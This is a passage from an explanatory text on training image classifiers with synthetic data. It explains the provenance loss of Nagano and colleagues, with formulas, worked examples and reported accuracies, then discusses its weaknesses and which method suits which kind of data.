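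In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) directly penalise a classifier for responding to an object's surroundings. They use an image generator to change the surroundings in real photographs while leaving the object unchanged. Comparing each photograph with its edited version shows which pixels changed, so nobody has to mark the object by hand.

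For each pixel at position (*u*, *v*), they average the change over the *C* colour channels of the original image *x* and the edited image *x̃*:

$$D(u,v)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}|\tilde{x}_{uvc}-x_{uvc}|$$

If the three channels change by 20, 30 and 40 brightness levels, *D* is 30. Otsu's method, a standard procedure, then chooses a threshold that separates pixels with large changes from those with small ones. The mask *M* is 0 where the change is above the threshold and 1 elsewhere. The pixels where *M* is 1 form the target region, which should contain the object.

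The *provenance loss* penalises gradients outside that region. If *f*ᵧ is the classifier's score for the correct class *y*, and *L*꜀ₗₛ the ordinary classification error, training minimises

$$L_{cls}+\lambda\,\big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_{\tilde{x}}f_y(\tilde{x})\big\|_2^2$$

Here ∇*f*ᵧ is the gradient of the score, the symbol ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in the classification experiments). Suppose the gradient is 0.3 at each of two pixels, one on a bird and one in the edited background. The bird pixel adds nothing to the penalty, because 1 − *M* is zero there. The background pixel adds 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009.

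The researchers trained ResNet-50 with and without this loss.

| Image collection | No edited images | Edited images | Edited images and provenance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 kinds of bird) | 70.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 71.4% | 80.7% |

The loss made little difference on CUB but a large difference on Waterbirds, where the background is strongly linked to bird type. The size of the gain on iWildCam is uncertain because the supplement to the conference version of *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* gives 77.7% and 80.8% instead of 83.5% and 84.4%.

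These results show that the loss can reduce reliance on backgrounds, but not that it reduces reliance on traces. The loss discourages the classifier from using anything in the edited area, whether ordinary water or a flaw left by the generator. Accuracy on synthetic test images would have helped to separate these two effects, but Nagano and colleagues did not report it.

#### Problems with the masks

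According to the supplement, only some of the masks capture the object accurately, and many include leftover background or artifacts. If the generator also changes the bird's feathers, they fall outside the target region and the loss trains the classifier to ignore them. If the generator leaves a patch of water unchanged, the classifier can keep using it.

The researchers tested errors of this kind by expanding or shrinking the target region by up to 30%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But they started from the same imperfect masks, so the test shows only that moving the region's edge matters little. In a related experiment, the network had to locate birds in pictures made by pasting part of one photograph into another, which provides exact masks. It scored 62.3% without the loss, 65.1% with the loss and exact masks, and 60.5% with the loss and random masks, so completely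 wrong masks do harm.

#### What a small gradient leaves out

Because a gradient describes only very small changes, a classifier can have a small gradient at every training image and still give a different answer when the background changes completely. Let *t* be the strength of a trace, with *t* = 0 in real images and *t* = 1 in synthetic ones, and compare two ways in which a classifier's score could depend on it:

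$$f(t)=20t-10\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(t)=10\tanh\big(10(t-0.5)\big)$$

Both scores rise from about −10 for real images to about +10 for synthetic ones, so both classifiers rely on the trace equally. One score is a straight line with a gradient of 20 everywhere (400 when squared). The other is a smooth step that is almost flat at both ends, with a gradient of about 0.018 at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 (0.0003 when squared). A penalty on gradients would therefore push training towards the step without reducing reliance on the trace.

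*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) makes a similar argument, with proofs for a simpler class of models. Penalising gradients protects against changes in irrelevant features only if the model is very smooth, and that much smoothing can lower its accuracy. The paper recommends limiting how far the output can move when the irrelevant features change by a set amount. In its two-dimensional example, this gave the right decision boundary without smoothing. The approach works less well when there are many irrelevant features, as in an image whose whole background is irrelevant.

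#### Traces on the object

The loss does not penalise reliance on a trace inside the target region. When a latent diffusion model edits an image, its decoder leaves a trace on the object too. This trace is faint, so the threshold would usually count the object's pixels as unchanged and put them in the target region. If a developer edited photographs of only one class, the classifier could recognise that class by the decoder's texture on the object without any penalty. Applying the same edits to every class would remove this clue.

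The method adds a modest amount of computation. In the bird-locating experiment, it raised memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes and the time for each pass through the data from 140 to 150 seconds. Training was still faster overall because the network needed only 15 passes instead of 50. But the method requires knowing which part of each picture is original, so it doesn't suit images that a model has generated entirely from a text prompt.

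### Choosing a method for the data available

Two-stage training is the best-supported method for balancing subgroups when a developer has some real images of each. Reweighting the real photographs in the second stage can improve results a little further. If the synthetic images are edited photographs, the provenance loss is worth trying against background shortcuts, as long as someone checks a sample of the masks.

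For a rare class, two-stage training would require synthetic examples of the common class as well. With the security labels, a developer could pretrain on equal numbers of synthetic intact and peeled-off labels, then train on the real scans, 240,000 of intact labels and 20,000 of peeled-off ones, counting each peeled-off scan 12 times. Whether an image is synthetic should then not predict its class, but *From Fake to Real* studied imbalance between subgroups, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

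The hardest case is the hospital that replaces only its patients' records with synthetic ones. A second training stage on real data would include only healthy people, so the classifier could learn to call everyone healthy. Reweighting can't supply the missing real patient records, and the provenance loss can't be used without the original pictures for comparison. If the records are scans, the developer could reconstruct the healthy ones with the generator's encoder and decoder, but would have no real patient scans to check the result against. Asking the hospital for synthetic records of both classes would be safer.
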